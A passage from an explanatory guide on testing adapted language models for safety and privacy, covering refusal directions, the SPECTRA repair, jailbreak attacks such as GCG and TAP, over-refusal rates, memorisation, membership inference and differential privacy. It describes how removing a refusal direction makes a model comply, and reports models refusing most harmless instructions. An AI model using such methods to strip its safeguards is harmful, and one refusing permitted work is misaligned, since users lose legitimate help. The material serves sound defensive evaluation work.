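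A single-letter answer is not good evidence of safety either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which models answered harmful requests that had been rewritten as multiple-choice questions. If a hospital trains its model to fill in a form, it should also test the model with harmful requests placed in that form. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers, which is $e$ raised to another language model's average loss per token on them. A high value suggests that the text is incoherent. Reading a few dozen flagged answers would reveal the same problem in less than an hour.

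Even when a model's answers make sense, the choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent. The result also depends on whether the grader measures compliance or harm, since a model can respond to a dangerous request with harmless general advice. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, compliance mostly rose over five passes through the training data while the measured harm fell.

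*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), which Vishnubhotla and colleagues summarise, showed that small changes in set-up can also have large effects. One such setting is the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a request 5 per cent of the time. A test that always takes the most probable token may never show that answer, but someone who asks ten times has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 per cent, chance of getting it at least once. The hospital should test with the settings that staff will use and repeat each request.

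Most harmful requests in standard benchmarks are single, plain questions. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues built, the median safety score was about 9.5 for the first answer and 5.5 for the third. Nearly every model would have looked safe in a test that stopped after one turn.

It is most useful to run the base and adapted models on identical prompts and settings, and to correct their scores for grader error using a separate set of expert labels for each. The owner should test the exact file it will deploy, because repeating the same training can produce a very different model. In one of Paramkusham's configurations, three training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced models that failed to refuse 2.0, 15.0 and 69.5 per cent of harmful requests.

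### Why refusals weaken

As a model reads a prompt, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers can average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is called the refusal direction. Adding a good refusal direction to the activations for a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, and removing it from the activations for a harmful prompt makes the model comply.

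*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this direction to compare Llama-2-7b-chat with a version trained on medical text. The medical model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly. At the layer studied, the signal along the refusal direction was about a quarter weaker. Almost all of this loss came from a weaker signal from earlier layers, with hardly any from changes to that layer's own weights.

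In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) observed three related changes while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten deliberately harmful examples. Activations for harmful prompts moved away from the region associated with refusal, the region itself shifted, and training on the new task acted directly on that region. Training on harmful examples is closer to an attack than to training on hospital procedures, so their account may not fully explain the effects of training on harmless documents.

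The multilingual results also make it hard to judge how dangerous an adapted model is by how far its internal representations moved. Hawkins and colleagues found that English training moved the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts furthest in five of six models, yet the English versions often behaved most like the original. In the two Llama models, compliance with harmful requests rose most where the direction moved least. Inspecting the weights or activations can help explain a bad test result, but an owner still needs to test the model with harmful requests.

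### SPECTRA: strengthening the remaining signal

Chhabra and colleagues built SPECTRA, a repair that edits the adapted model's weights without further training. It takes the refusal direction $r$ from the base model and applies it at the layer where refusal now appears in the adapted model.

The software then runs harmful prompts through the adapted model and records the outputs of a weight matrix $W$ in that layer. It finds the main patterns in those outputs and builds a matrix $\Pi$ that keeps the part of any output matching them and discards the rest. The new weights are

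$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. If the layer used to turn an input $x$ into the output $h = Wx$, it now produces

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top}\Pi h)\, r.$$

The term in brackets is a single number measuring how much of the refusal signal is in the part of $h$ that $\Pi$ keeps. The edit adds $r$ in proportion to that number, so it amplifies any signal already there. It noticeably pushes the model towards refusal on harmful prompts that still produce some signal, and should hardly affect harmless prompts that produce almost none.

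The formula does not guarantee that harmless prompts will have a weak signal. The software builds $\Pi$ from harmful prompts alone, and for the Llama models it kept between 51 and 76 per cent of the possible patterns, which is a loose filter. In measurements at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, however, the edit responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. It was much less selective with the adapted model's own refusal direction, which is one reason for taking $r$ from the base model. If an attacker finds a prompt that suppresses the signal, the edit has little left to amplify, and if the number in the formula's brackets turns negative, the edit pushes the model away from refusal.

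Chhabra and colleagues tested five publicly available adapted models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair. GCG is an attack that uses the model's weights to find a string of characters that gets past its refusals. In TAP, another language model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

| Adapted model | Plain requests | GCG | TAP | Requests from the model's own field |
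|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 22 → 0 | 28.78 → 11.56 |
| Llama-2 7B, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 28 → 0 | 8.45 → 7.05 |
| Gemma-2 9B, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.44 |
| Gemma-2 9B, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 8 → 10 | 71.83 → 7.04 |

SPECTRA worked best on the two Gemma models, despite one slightly worse result, and helped the Llama finance model least. The three Llama models already refused every plain request before the repair, so their weaknesses appeared only under attack or in their own fields. The table doesn't include the original chat models, so it can't show how much of the weakness came from adaptation.

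The results on requests from each model's own field are probably the best evidence for the method, because the repair used no medical, legal or financial safety data. The plain requests, however, came from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the prompts Chhabra and colleagues used to find $r$.

The repair caused few extra refusals of harmless requests. On 1,000 general instructions, the false-refusal rate changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points, while an older way of adding the refusal direction raised it by 94 points on average. These were ordinary instructions, so a repaired model could still refuse a legitimate request that sounds dangerous, such as a pharmacist asking what dose of a sedative would kill a child.

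SPECTRA needs the weights of both the base and the adapted model, so a hospital that trained an open model can use the method, but a customer of a hosted service can't. Each model also needed its own settings. The edited model has to be tested again. The Gemma finance model, for instance, lost 5 points on BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test.

### Other repairs and their costs

Safety replay is a precaution that mixes examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In Paramkusham's experiments, it led to fewer refusals. For the two models that had working refusals, the share of unrefused requests was 9.6 percentage points higher with replay than with ordinary training. For Gemma trained on medical data, it was 44.7 points higher.

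The replayed examples probably caused the increase. They were answers that people had preferred in HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations from Anthropic, and most were helpful replies, not refusals. When Paramkusham trained Gemma on such answers alone, its rate of unrefused requests rose from 1.5 to 24.5 per cent. The replay runs in law and finance also used over four times as much domain data as the ordinary runs, which could have contributed. But the medical runs, where the increase was largest, used the same 9,502 examples with and without replay. The experiment is therefore a warning about the choice of safety data, and gives little evidence about what replaying real refusals would do.

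Paramkusham also tried preference training, in which the model learns to favour one answer over another. It had no effect on refusals, but the training had failed. The loss stayed near 0.693 ($\ln 2$), its value when a model has learned no preference between the two answers.

SafeLoRA works on the LoRA matrices after training. It compares a chat model with the version from before its developer taught it to follow instructions and refuse, and uses the difference to limit changes that might undo that training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on which SafeLoRA version one picks. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school mathematics, the safest version cut flagged answers from 6.9 to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy on the task fell from 68.5 to 49.7 per cent. Another version had 3.2 per cent flagged answers and kept accuracy at 67.8 per cent. For Qwen3-8B trained on science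 questions, the safest version was worse than ordinary LoRA on both measures.

RefusalGuard acts during training. Asif and Amiri leave the original weights fixed and train small modules that edit the activations, with a penalty on

$$\lVert P(\tilde h - h)\rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is an activation before the edit, $\tilde h$ is the same activation after it, and $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the refusal directions. The model can change freely in other directions. They report that attacks succeeded about as often as on the original models, and that results on the new tasks were competitive.

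The easiest measure is to remind the model in the prompt to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tried this on the 17 models that had violated the ethical principles most often, and the average violation rate fell only from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. With the reminder, the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma refused 96.3 per cent of harmless instructions, up from 7.0 per cent, which made the robot almost useless. A safety test made up only of harmful requests would not have revealed this.

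### Loss of general ability

Adaptation can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the documents. Wnuan lost 5.17 points of general ability, even though its fine-tuning data included general examples. Its acceptable answers to questions about the enterprise rose by far more, so the tradeoff was probably worthwhile. Whether it would be worthwhile for a hospital depends on which abilities suffer. Knowing less about film history would do no harm on a ward, but the model needs to convert doses between units and read pages that the search system supplies. The hospital should report these abilities separately.

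An average can also hide differences in how models change. Paramkusham tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, with scores from 0 to 1. Gemma fell from 0.531 to 0.462 after medical training but only to 0.523 after legal training. Llama 3.2 1B gained about 0.02 from legal and financial training.

Small losses are easier to detect by comparing the two models question by question. Out of $n$ questions, let $b$ be the number that only the base model answers correctly and $c$ the number that only the adapted model does. The change in accuracy and its approximate 95 per cent margin are

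$$\frac{c-b}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \pm\frac{1.96\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose the hospital asks 1,000 independent questions, and the adapted model loses 60 correct answers and gains 40. Its accuracy has fallen by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points. If the hospital compared only the two totals, at accuracies around 70 per cent, the margin would be about 4 points. The list of 60 lost answers is also worth reading, because a cluster of errors in unit conversion matters more than the drop in average accuracy.

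General ability is a poor guide to safety. When Hawkins and colleagues compared a short general-knowledge test with the refusal results, they found that compliance with harmful requests rose along with general ability in some models, but rose as general ability fell in Llama-3.2-1B. A model can also give fewer harmful answers because it has stopped working properly. After training, Qwen3-0.6B complied with far fewer harmful requests, but also with fewer harmless ones.

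Specialised training doesn't even guarantee better results in the specialty. Liu and colleagues gave their models 287 questions from Japan's medical licensing examination, and the medical models tended to score lower than general models of similar size. Some may have had trouble with Japanese, as most did better on an English examination.

### Tests for a particular field

General safety tests can fail to show that a model complies with harmful requests specific to its field. Before Chhabra and colleagues repaired it, the medical Llama model refused every plain request on the general test but complied with 28.8 per cent of harmful medical requests. The Gemma finance model complied with 21 per cent of general requests and 71.8 per cent of financial ones.

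Published professional rules are a good starting point for writing refusal tests. Liu and colleagues built their benchmark by having five language models write 3,350 candidate requests that broke the Japanese guidelines. They kept the 1,935 that at least two of five other models refused. This filter removes many harmless questions, but it also removes harmful ones that most models fail to recognise, which may be the most important to test. A hospital should have a clinician review the discarded requests.

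People will have to write some of the test requests themselves. GPT-4.1 refused to write instructions for three of Nakao and Takemoto's nine categories, so they used a smaller model for those. The models they tested refused obviously destructive instructions more often than plausible ones about adjusting a device or delaying an emergency response. For a hospital ward, "record the second dose as given on time, even though it was early" is probably a better test than a question about bombs.

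Every harmful request should have a harmless counterpart in similar words. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote all 270 of their instructions this way, and the models refused an average of 11.9 per cent of the harmless versions. Across all 72 models, those that refused more harmful instructions did not generally refuse more harmless ones, but within the Claude and Gemini families they tended to.

### Who decides what the model should refuse

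Pairing requests in this way assumes that somebody knows which ones the model should refuse. One of Nakao and Takemoto's harmful instructions is for the robot to increase the oxygen from a patient's life-support machine immediately. GPT-5 classified this as a violation of medical ethics. The instruction would be dangerous coming from a visitor, but a doctor might have good reason to give it. It doesn't identify the speaker, so a refusal could be right or wrong. A test for a real hospital has to state the user's role and what that person may authorise.

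The same problem affects the "minimal refusal rates" in the Pentagon document that Biddle described. The department has an understandable complaint if a model won't summarise a battlefield report because it mentions weapons. A low overall refusal rate is still a bad target. Let $u$ be the share of requests that the model ought to refuse, $f$ the share of legitimate requests that it refuses, and $s$ the share of improper requests that it refuses. The overall refusal rate is then

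$$R = (1-u)f + us.$$

A model can lower its overall refusal rate, $R$, by refusing fewer legitimate requests or fewer improper ones. Suppose 1 per cent of requests are improper and two models each refuse 2 per cent of legitimate requests. The first model also refuses 95 per cent of improper requests, so its $R$ is 2.93 per cent. The second refuses no improper requests, so its $R$ is 1.98 per cent. The second model does better against a target for low $R$ only because it helps with every improper request. A contract should therefore set separate limits for $f$ and $s$, and describe the requests that count towards each.

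There are reasonable arguments for letting either the owner or the developer control that description. The owner knows the work, the law that applies to it and who may give which orders. A developer that knows nothing about a classified task will probably make the model refuse too much or too little. But the owner also benefits when the model complies, and some of the people refusals protect, such as patients or civilians in a war zone, are not parties to the contract. The developer has its own reputation and usage rules to defend, although it also wants to keep the customer.

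It makes sense for the owner to draft the list of requests, and for someone who doesn't answer to the team deploying the model to approve it before testing starts. In a hospital, the ethics committee could approve it. Lawyers with the right clearance would need to review a military list, which would probably be secret. If it were, outsiders who heard that a military model's refusal rate had fallen couldn't tell whether the model had stopped refusing legitimate requests or started helping with improper ones.

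## Testing whether the model reveals its documents

Training a model to refuse questions about a document doesn't remove the document from its weights. If a hospital trains its model on patients' notes, the model may refuse to discuss them but still reveal them when someone finds a wording that the refusal training didn't cover. The hospital has to find out how much the model could reveal to someone who tries to extract the notes.

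A model can leak its documents in three ways. It may reproduce a passage word for word. It may reveal a fact in other words, for example by answering "yes" when a visitor asks whether a named patient takes antidepressants. Or its behaviour may show only that a particular document was in the training set, which can still do harm. If the hospital trained the model on its HIV clinic's records, anyone who can tell that a person's record was included learns that person's diagnosis.

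### Passages word for word

To test for verbatim leaks, an auditor gives the model the start of a training document and compares its continuation with the original. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026) applies a definition from research on language models to electronic health records (EHRs). A passage $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if a $k$-token string $p$ comes immediately before $s$ in the training data, and the model produces $s$ from $p$ when the software always picks the most probable next token. Always picking the most probable token makes the test repeatable, but it misses passages that the model produces only occasionally. As with tests of refusals, the auditor should also sample several continuations at the settings that staff use.

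A model can correctly continue a hospital document without having memorised it, because much hospital prose is predictable. The auditor therefore needs to run the same test on similar documents held out of training and compare the results.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tested this on a model trained from scratch on the de-identified records of 228,508 patients. Each record was a sequence of tokens for items such as diagnoses, drugs and test results. For 3,000 patients in the training data and 3,000 outside it, they gave the model up to 400 tokens of the patient's record and had it generate the next 100. More context helped in both groups, but even with 320 to 400 tokens, the model did only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points better on the patients it had trained on than on the others.

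To check that the test could detect memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the model on only 1,000 patients for far too long. With enough context, that copy reproduced its training records almost perfectly, and it did much worse on other patients. The same test design would work well for a large language model trained on clinical letters, but the main model's low leakage is weak evidence about such a model, because the main model has only 49.5 million parameters and doesn't write prose.

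### Facts in other words

A search for matching text will miss a leak like the "yes" about antidepressants. The auditor has to ask for the fact directly, in several wordings, and again compare the results with those for people or documents outside the training data.

Stibbe and Placidi's team chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with a diagnosis of depression. They prompted the model with just enough of each record to distinguish that patient from everyone else in the training data, left out the diagnosis, and generated 20 continuations for each patient. In the version with the lowest validation loss, 16.4 per cent of the continuations for training patients contained the diagnosis, compared with 16.8 per cent for held-out patients. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to +1.6 points, so the test found no leak but could have missed a small one. The prompts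 were also short, and some diagnoses come so late in a record that the continuations may have ended before reaching them.

For patients without depression, the model produced the diagnosis in 11 to 12 per cent of continuations. It could therefore infer a little about who was depressed, and it did so equally well for patients who were not in its training data. Such an inference can still harm the patient, but deleting the patient's record from that data would not prevent it.

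The owner has already written much of this test, because the closed-book questions that check what the model has learned can also check for leaks. A correct answer about procedure 14 is a leak if the person asking has no right to read that procedure.

### Canaries

Real documents are hard to test with because the auditor can't be sure how easily a model could guess their contents. The auditor can avoid this problem by planting a canary, which is a randomly generated secret, in the training data. If the model assigns the canary a higher probability than other secrets generated the same way, the model must have learned it from that data.

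Suppose the hospital adds the sentence "The archive code for ward 31 is 4827" for a ward that doesn't exist. There are 10,000 possible four-digit codes. After training, the auditor computes the probability that the model gives to each of the 10,000 versions of the sentence and sorts them. The canary's exposure is

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the canary}).$$

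If the true code ranks third, its exposure is $13.29 - 1.58 = 11.70$. First place would give 13.29 and last place 0. A model that had learned nothing about the code would be equally likely to put it at any rank, so it would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of ranking it third or higher. Unlearned canaries have an average exposure of about 1.44, because a few rank near the top by chance and score highly. A high exposure shows that training left a trace of the code, but not that the model would write the code for someone who asked.

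An auditor should plant many canaries, because each one provides only one observation. Some should appear once and others ten or twenty times, since real documents also recur in e-mails and training slides. The auditor can then compare the planted canaries with a matching set that was never planted. Like invented procedures, planted canaries belong in a test copy that staff never use.

Stibbe and colleagues used the simplest possible canary, a random label A or B at the end of every patient's record. They used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the model recovered the labels. Here the AUC is the chance that the model rates A as more likely for a random patient labelled A than for one labelled B, and guessing gives 0.5. During training the AUC rose from 0.512 to 0.549, while for held-out patients it stayed between 0.498 and 0.503. The deliberately overtrained copy reached 1.000.

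An AUC of 0.549 is a small effect, but with so many patients it is clearly not chance. The share of patients whose correct label got a probability above 55 per cent was 3.6 points higher than the share whose wrong label did, a difference of about 8,200 people. For nearly all of them the model had only a slight preference, and the label was meaningless. The result therefore shows that individual records left traces in the model, but not that anyone could recover a diagnosis.

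### Membership inference

Membership inference tests for the most basic kind of leak, which is whether the model reveals that a given document was in its training set. Models tend to assign higher probability to text they trained on. But they also assign high probability to plain, formulaic text, so good tests compare the adapted model's probability with that of a reference model that never saw the document. The auditor computes a score from this comparison for both training documents and held-out ones, and flags every document that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR), or hit rate, is the share of training documents that the test flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of held-out documents that it flags.

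The held-out documents must come from the same departments and period as the training documents. Otherwise the test may only detect differences between the two groups.

Auditors judge these tests at low false-positive rates because an attacker usually has many candidates, few of whom were in the training set. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents are in the clinic's training data. A test with a 50 per cent hit rate and a 10 per cent false-positive rate flags 500 of them and 9,900 other people, so under 5 per cent of the people it flags are in the data. A test with a 10 per cent hit rate and a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate flags 100 patients and 99 others. An attacker would much prefer the second test because about half of the people it flags are in the data.

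An average score can hide a test's success in identifying a small share of records. A test that identifies 1 per cent of training records with certainty, and guesses about all the others, has an AUC of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Among 228,508 patients, it would still expose nearly 2,300, who are likely to be those with rare diseases or unusual histories.

Published tests are also hard to compare. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal looked at four prominent programs that generate artificial patient records, all published with membership results. HALO's developers treated the closest half of the records as members and reported accuracy. When such a test does little better than guessing, it also flags nearly half of the non-members, so its accuracy gives almost no information about performance at low false-positive rates. CEHR-GPT's developers removed the order of events from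 each patient's history before comparing records, which lost some of the information that makes a patient recognisable.

### Differential privacy and how to audit it

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work. Differential privacy limits what any attack could achieve, by making the trained model depend very little on any single record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

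$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that training gives nearly the same range of results with or without the record. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the weights in one training step and then adds random noise.

The definition gives auditors a way to check a claimed $\varepsilon$. Let $S$ be the set of trained models for which a membership test flags a particular record. If the record was in the training data, the model falls in $S$ with probability TPR, and if it was not, with probability FPR. The definition then requires

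$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

A 10 per cent hit rate at 1 per cent false positives gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, when $\delta$ is negligible. If the engineers claimed $\varepsilon = 1$, something is wrong with their training code or their calculation. If they claimed 8, the result is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, since a better test might give a higher bound. The formula also shows why low false-positive rates are informative, since a 60 per cent hit rate at 50 per cent false positives gives a bound of only 0.18.

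Both rates are estimates, and the false-positive rate is often based on only a few cases. A cautious auditor uses the low end of the 95 per cent interval for the hit rate and the high end for the false-positive rate. The following shows how this changes the bound of 2.3, assuming equal numbers of training and held-out records and independent results.

| Records in each group | Hits | False positives | Bound from the raw rates | Bound after sampling error |
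|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.3 | none |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

With no false positives, the raw formula gives infinity, while the cautious calculation gives about 3.1 for 1,000 records in each group and 100 hits. The auditor should also choose the threshold on one set of records and measure the rates on another, because the threshold that performs best on a particular sample does so partly by chance.

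Strictly, the derivation applies to many training runs, some with a given record and some without it, which would be too expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed methods that use many random canaries in a single run instead, but the statistics are more complicated.

The failure of a weak attack is poor evidence that a model is safe. *Differentially Private and Fairness-Audited Score Diffusion for Irregular Longitudinal Health Records* (2026), which develops a generator of artificial patient data, makes this point about its own tests. It reports the formal guarantee alongside membership and canary tests and does not treat an AUC near 0.5 as proof that the data are safe to release.

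### What the privacy guarantee leaves out

The definition protects one record, but a patient may have twenty. With twenty notes in the training data and $\varepsilon = 1$ for each, the simplest guarantee for the patient as a whole is $\varepsilon = 20$, which is too weak to be useful. User-level differential privacy instead treats all of a person's records as one unit. Chen, Afonja and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning*, used it to protect everything each employee wrote in a collection of e-mails from the energy company Enron. They describe it as stricter and more demanding than protecting single e-mails. An organisation similarly needs to choose which records to protect as one unit, because the announcement of a new trial may be in a contract, three e-mails and a set of slides.

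Privacy also conflicts with the reason for training. Suppose the archive code is in one document, and a model that never saw it would guess it once in 10,000 attempts. If the training protects that document with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, the adapted model can give the right code at most 2.7 times in 10,000. This limit applies to authorised staff as well as to attackers. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is about 30 per cent, which allows both recall and leaks. Strong differential privacy therefore suits a hospital that wants its model to learn general patterns from patients' records. It does not suit teaching the forty-minute rule, unless the rule is in many documents that the guarantee treats as separate.

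The noise degrades even general patterns. *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (Sun, Zahid and colleagues, 2025) used private methods to generate artificial medical, legal and financial text, then trained classifiers on it and tested them on real text. For one method, based on DP-SGD, the average score on posts about drug side effects fell from 69.5 out of 100 without a privacy limit to 41.6 at $\varepsilon = 4$, slightly below the 41.8 from always guessing the most common label. A method that steers generated text towards the private text without training on it still scored 62.1. Classifiers trained on the real posts scored 80.7. A model that answers questions might lose more or less.

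Pretraining on similar public text can recover some of the loss. Chen, Afonja and colleagues selected a mixture of public datasets for pretraining before private training on the Enron e-mails, which cut the model's perplexity on unseen e-mails by 16 per cent compared with other mixtures. But this pretraining may also make the private text easier to detect.

### How adapted models leak in practice

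Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested that concern in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, using open models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, mainly from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families. Both families were trained on the Pile, a public collection, so the researchers could check how close the "private" data were to the pretraining data. Some datasets came from the Pile itself or from held-out parts of it, including books, computer code and Enron e-mails. Two others, English chat summaries and German Wikipedia, were less similar to the Pile.

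They compared four ways of adapting a model: training all the weights, training only the last layer, LoRA, and prefix tuning, which trains vectors added ahead of the text. The table gives the AUC of their strongest membership test on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. In that test, the attacker has a reference model trained in the same way on other data from the same source.

| Method | Less similar data: no privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Pile data: no privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
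|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Without differential privacy, the test separated training documents from others almost perfectly. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$, it still did much better than guessing. This is the most useful finding for an owner, because ordinary adaptation has no privacy limit.

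Marek and colleagues conclude that data closer to the pretraining data leak more, even without any overlap. Exact overlap made no further difference. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the average AUC was 0.76 for books the model had seen in pretraining and 0.77 for unseen books from the same collection. The effect of similarity is less certain than the conclusion suggests, since chat summaries averaged 0.78, about the same as the books, and only German Wikipedia, at 0.67, was clearly lower. With a weaker attack that uses the public base model as the reference, Pile data leaked slightly more, at 0.55 against 0.51.

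That weaker attack is the easiest for an outsider to run against a model built on an open base. It scored an average of 0.88 to 0.97 without differential privacy, but was close to guessing with it. The attack needs the model's token probabilities, so an interface that returns only text would make it much harder.

The figures at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ need more care. If training and held-out documents come at random from the same pool and $\delta$ is negligible, the definition of differential privacy limits the AUC of any membership test to

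$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}},$$

which is 0.525 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Most of the figures in those columns are higher, and the highest single result, for computer code, was 0.80. They can't all be leakage from a correctly private model. Marek and colleagues report the best result from a search over attack settings, which inflates it somewhat. The two groups of documents may also have differed in some way, or the private training may have had a fault. The comparison of methods at this level therefore deserves little weight. At $\varepsilon = 8$ the limit is 0.9997, so those figures are consistent with the theory.

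LoRA leaked relatively little in most of the tests, which gives an owner some reason to prefer it. Canary exposure at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ was also reassuringly low, at about 1.44, the average for canaries that a model hasn't learned. The paper contradicts itself on prefix tuning, describing it as the most vulnerable method to extraction in the results section and the least vulnerable in the discussion. Marek and colleagues report AUC but not hit rates at low false-positive rates, so their tables don't show how many individual documents an attacker could identify with confidence.

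### Health records and England's Foresight model

Memorised records can affect patients even if nobody attacks the model. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) examines models that diagnose disease from electrocardiograms, chest X-rays and health records. When the training data included a patient's old records, the model's later predictions for that patient could shift towards the patient's earlier health. The effect became rarer and weaker with time but could persist for decades. A person who was healthy when the model was trained might therefore get a falsely reassuring result years later. Hospitals are especially exposed because they use models on the same patients whose records they train on. A test would compare later predictions for patients in the training data with those for similar patients outside it.

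England's Foresight is a pilot project that uses a model trained on health records to predict medical events. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre involved in developing it, says it has access to de-identified data from the 57 million people living in England. *UK AI 2025* (2025), a set of slides about the project, puts the data at about 8 billion events from eight datasets. The model and its predictions stay inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a controlled platform for research, and industry partners can't use the model.

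That containment is the main protection against leaks, and Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks it should stay in place. He called building powerful generative models that protect patients' privacy "an open, unsolved scientific problem", as ZME Science reports. As of early October 2026, there is no known public audit of leakage from Foresight. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, argues that researchers should take findings out of the secure environment and leave the model inside, since nobody can easily check what patient data its weights contain. It also claims that the project stopped for breaking the rules before its researchers had asked for any results to leave the environment, and that their August preprint therefore contains none. This is one side's account, as medConfidential is a long-standing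 critic of such projects.

Auditors could test Foresight inside the environment and release only the totals. Showing that someone is in the training data would reveal little about them, because nearly everyone in England is in it. Auditors would instead need to test whether the model reveals diagnoses and other facts about individuals. They would have few people outside the training data to use for comparison, unless the developers had held some patients out at random.

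### Leaks between colleagues

Most people who can query a private model are authorised to use it, but many of them are not allowed to read every document it was trained on. A hospital porter and a psychiatrist might use the same model. Analysts with different clearances might do so too, if the Pentagon carries out its plan to train models on classified data. The model's owner has to choose where to enforce the document permissions.

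**Separate models.** The owner can train one model for each access level, using only the documents that users at that level may read. *DOMBA* (2024) calls this the basic approach. It gives the strongest protection, because a model can't reveal a document it never trained on. Three nested clearance levels need only three models, but the approach becomes impractical when permissions combine freely. Ten projects with separate access lists could require up to 1,024 models. Small LoRA files take less storage than whole models, but *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach also scales poorly when permissions change. If the owner restricts a document, every file trained on it needs replacing.

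DOMBA trains two models on different groups of access levels and combines their probabilities with a harmonic mean, which keeps the result close to the smaller one. If one model gives a secret code a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.0001, the combined value is about 0.0002, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The combined model keeps knowledge common to both groups, including any secret they share, so the owner has to divide the documents so that no secret is in both. The method also hides restricted facts from people who are entitled to see them.

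**Access-aware training.** A single model can learn to answer or refuse according to the user's permissions. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) trains the model to work out, as part of producing its answer, whether the user is authorised. The paper reports more correct refusals with little loss of accuracy, and resistance to attacks written by people, by language models and by an automated search. However, the restricted facts remain in the weights that all users share, and ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the learned refusals that protect them. An owner shouldn't rely on this training alone to protect anything that would do serious harm if it leaked.

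**Retrieval with permissions.** The owner can train the model only on material that every user may read and leave the rest to retrieval, so that changing a permission only requires editing a list. Testers can check the search log for each role to see whether the system ever supplied a forbidden passage, which is much easier than judging whether an answer reveals one. They should also check saved conversations and stored answers, which can carry a restricted passage from one user to another. For restricted material, this is usually the best of the three approaches, even where training would give better answers.

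Whichever arrangement the owner chooses, testers should ask the same questions from accounts with different permissions and count how often the model answers when it should refuse and refuses when it should answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) does this with databases and written access rules, which determine the correct response to each request in advance. For documents, testers can estimate how often a model would guess correctly by asking the same questions of one that was never trained on the restricted material.

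The wording of refusals needs testing as well. A reply such as "You are not cleared for the second-dose trial" confirms that the trial exists. Testers can pair each question about a restricted document with one about a document that doesn't exist, and check that an unauthorised user gets the same reply to both.

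## Checking the training data and finding changes no test anticipated

Training a separate model for each access level protects a restricted document only if the engineers left it out of the training data. Somebody may have saved a copy in the wrong folder, or a contractor may have trained on last year's archive. The owner needs evidence of what the model was trained on, and also needs to look for changes in its behaviour that nobody thought to test for.

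### Records that nobody can quietly change

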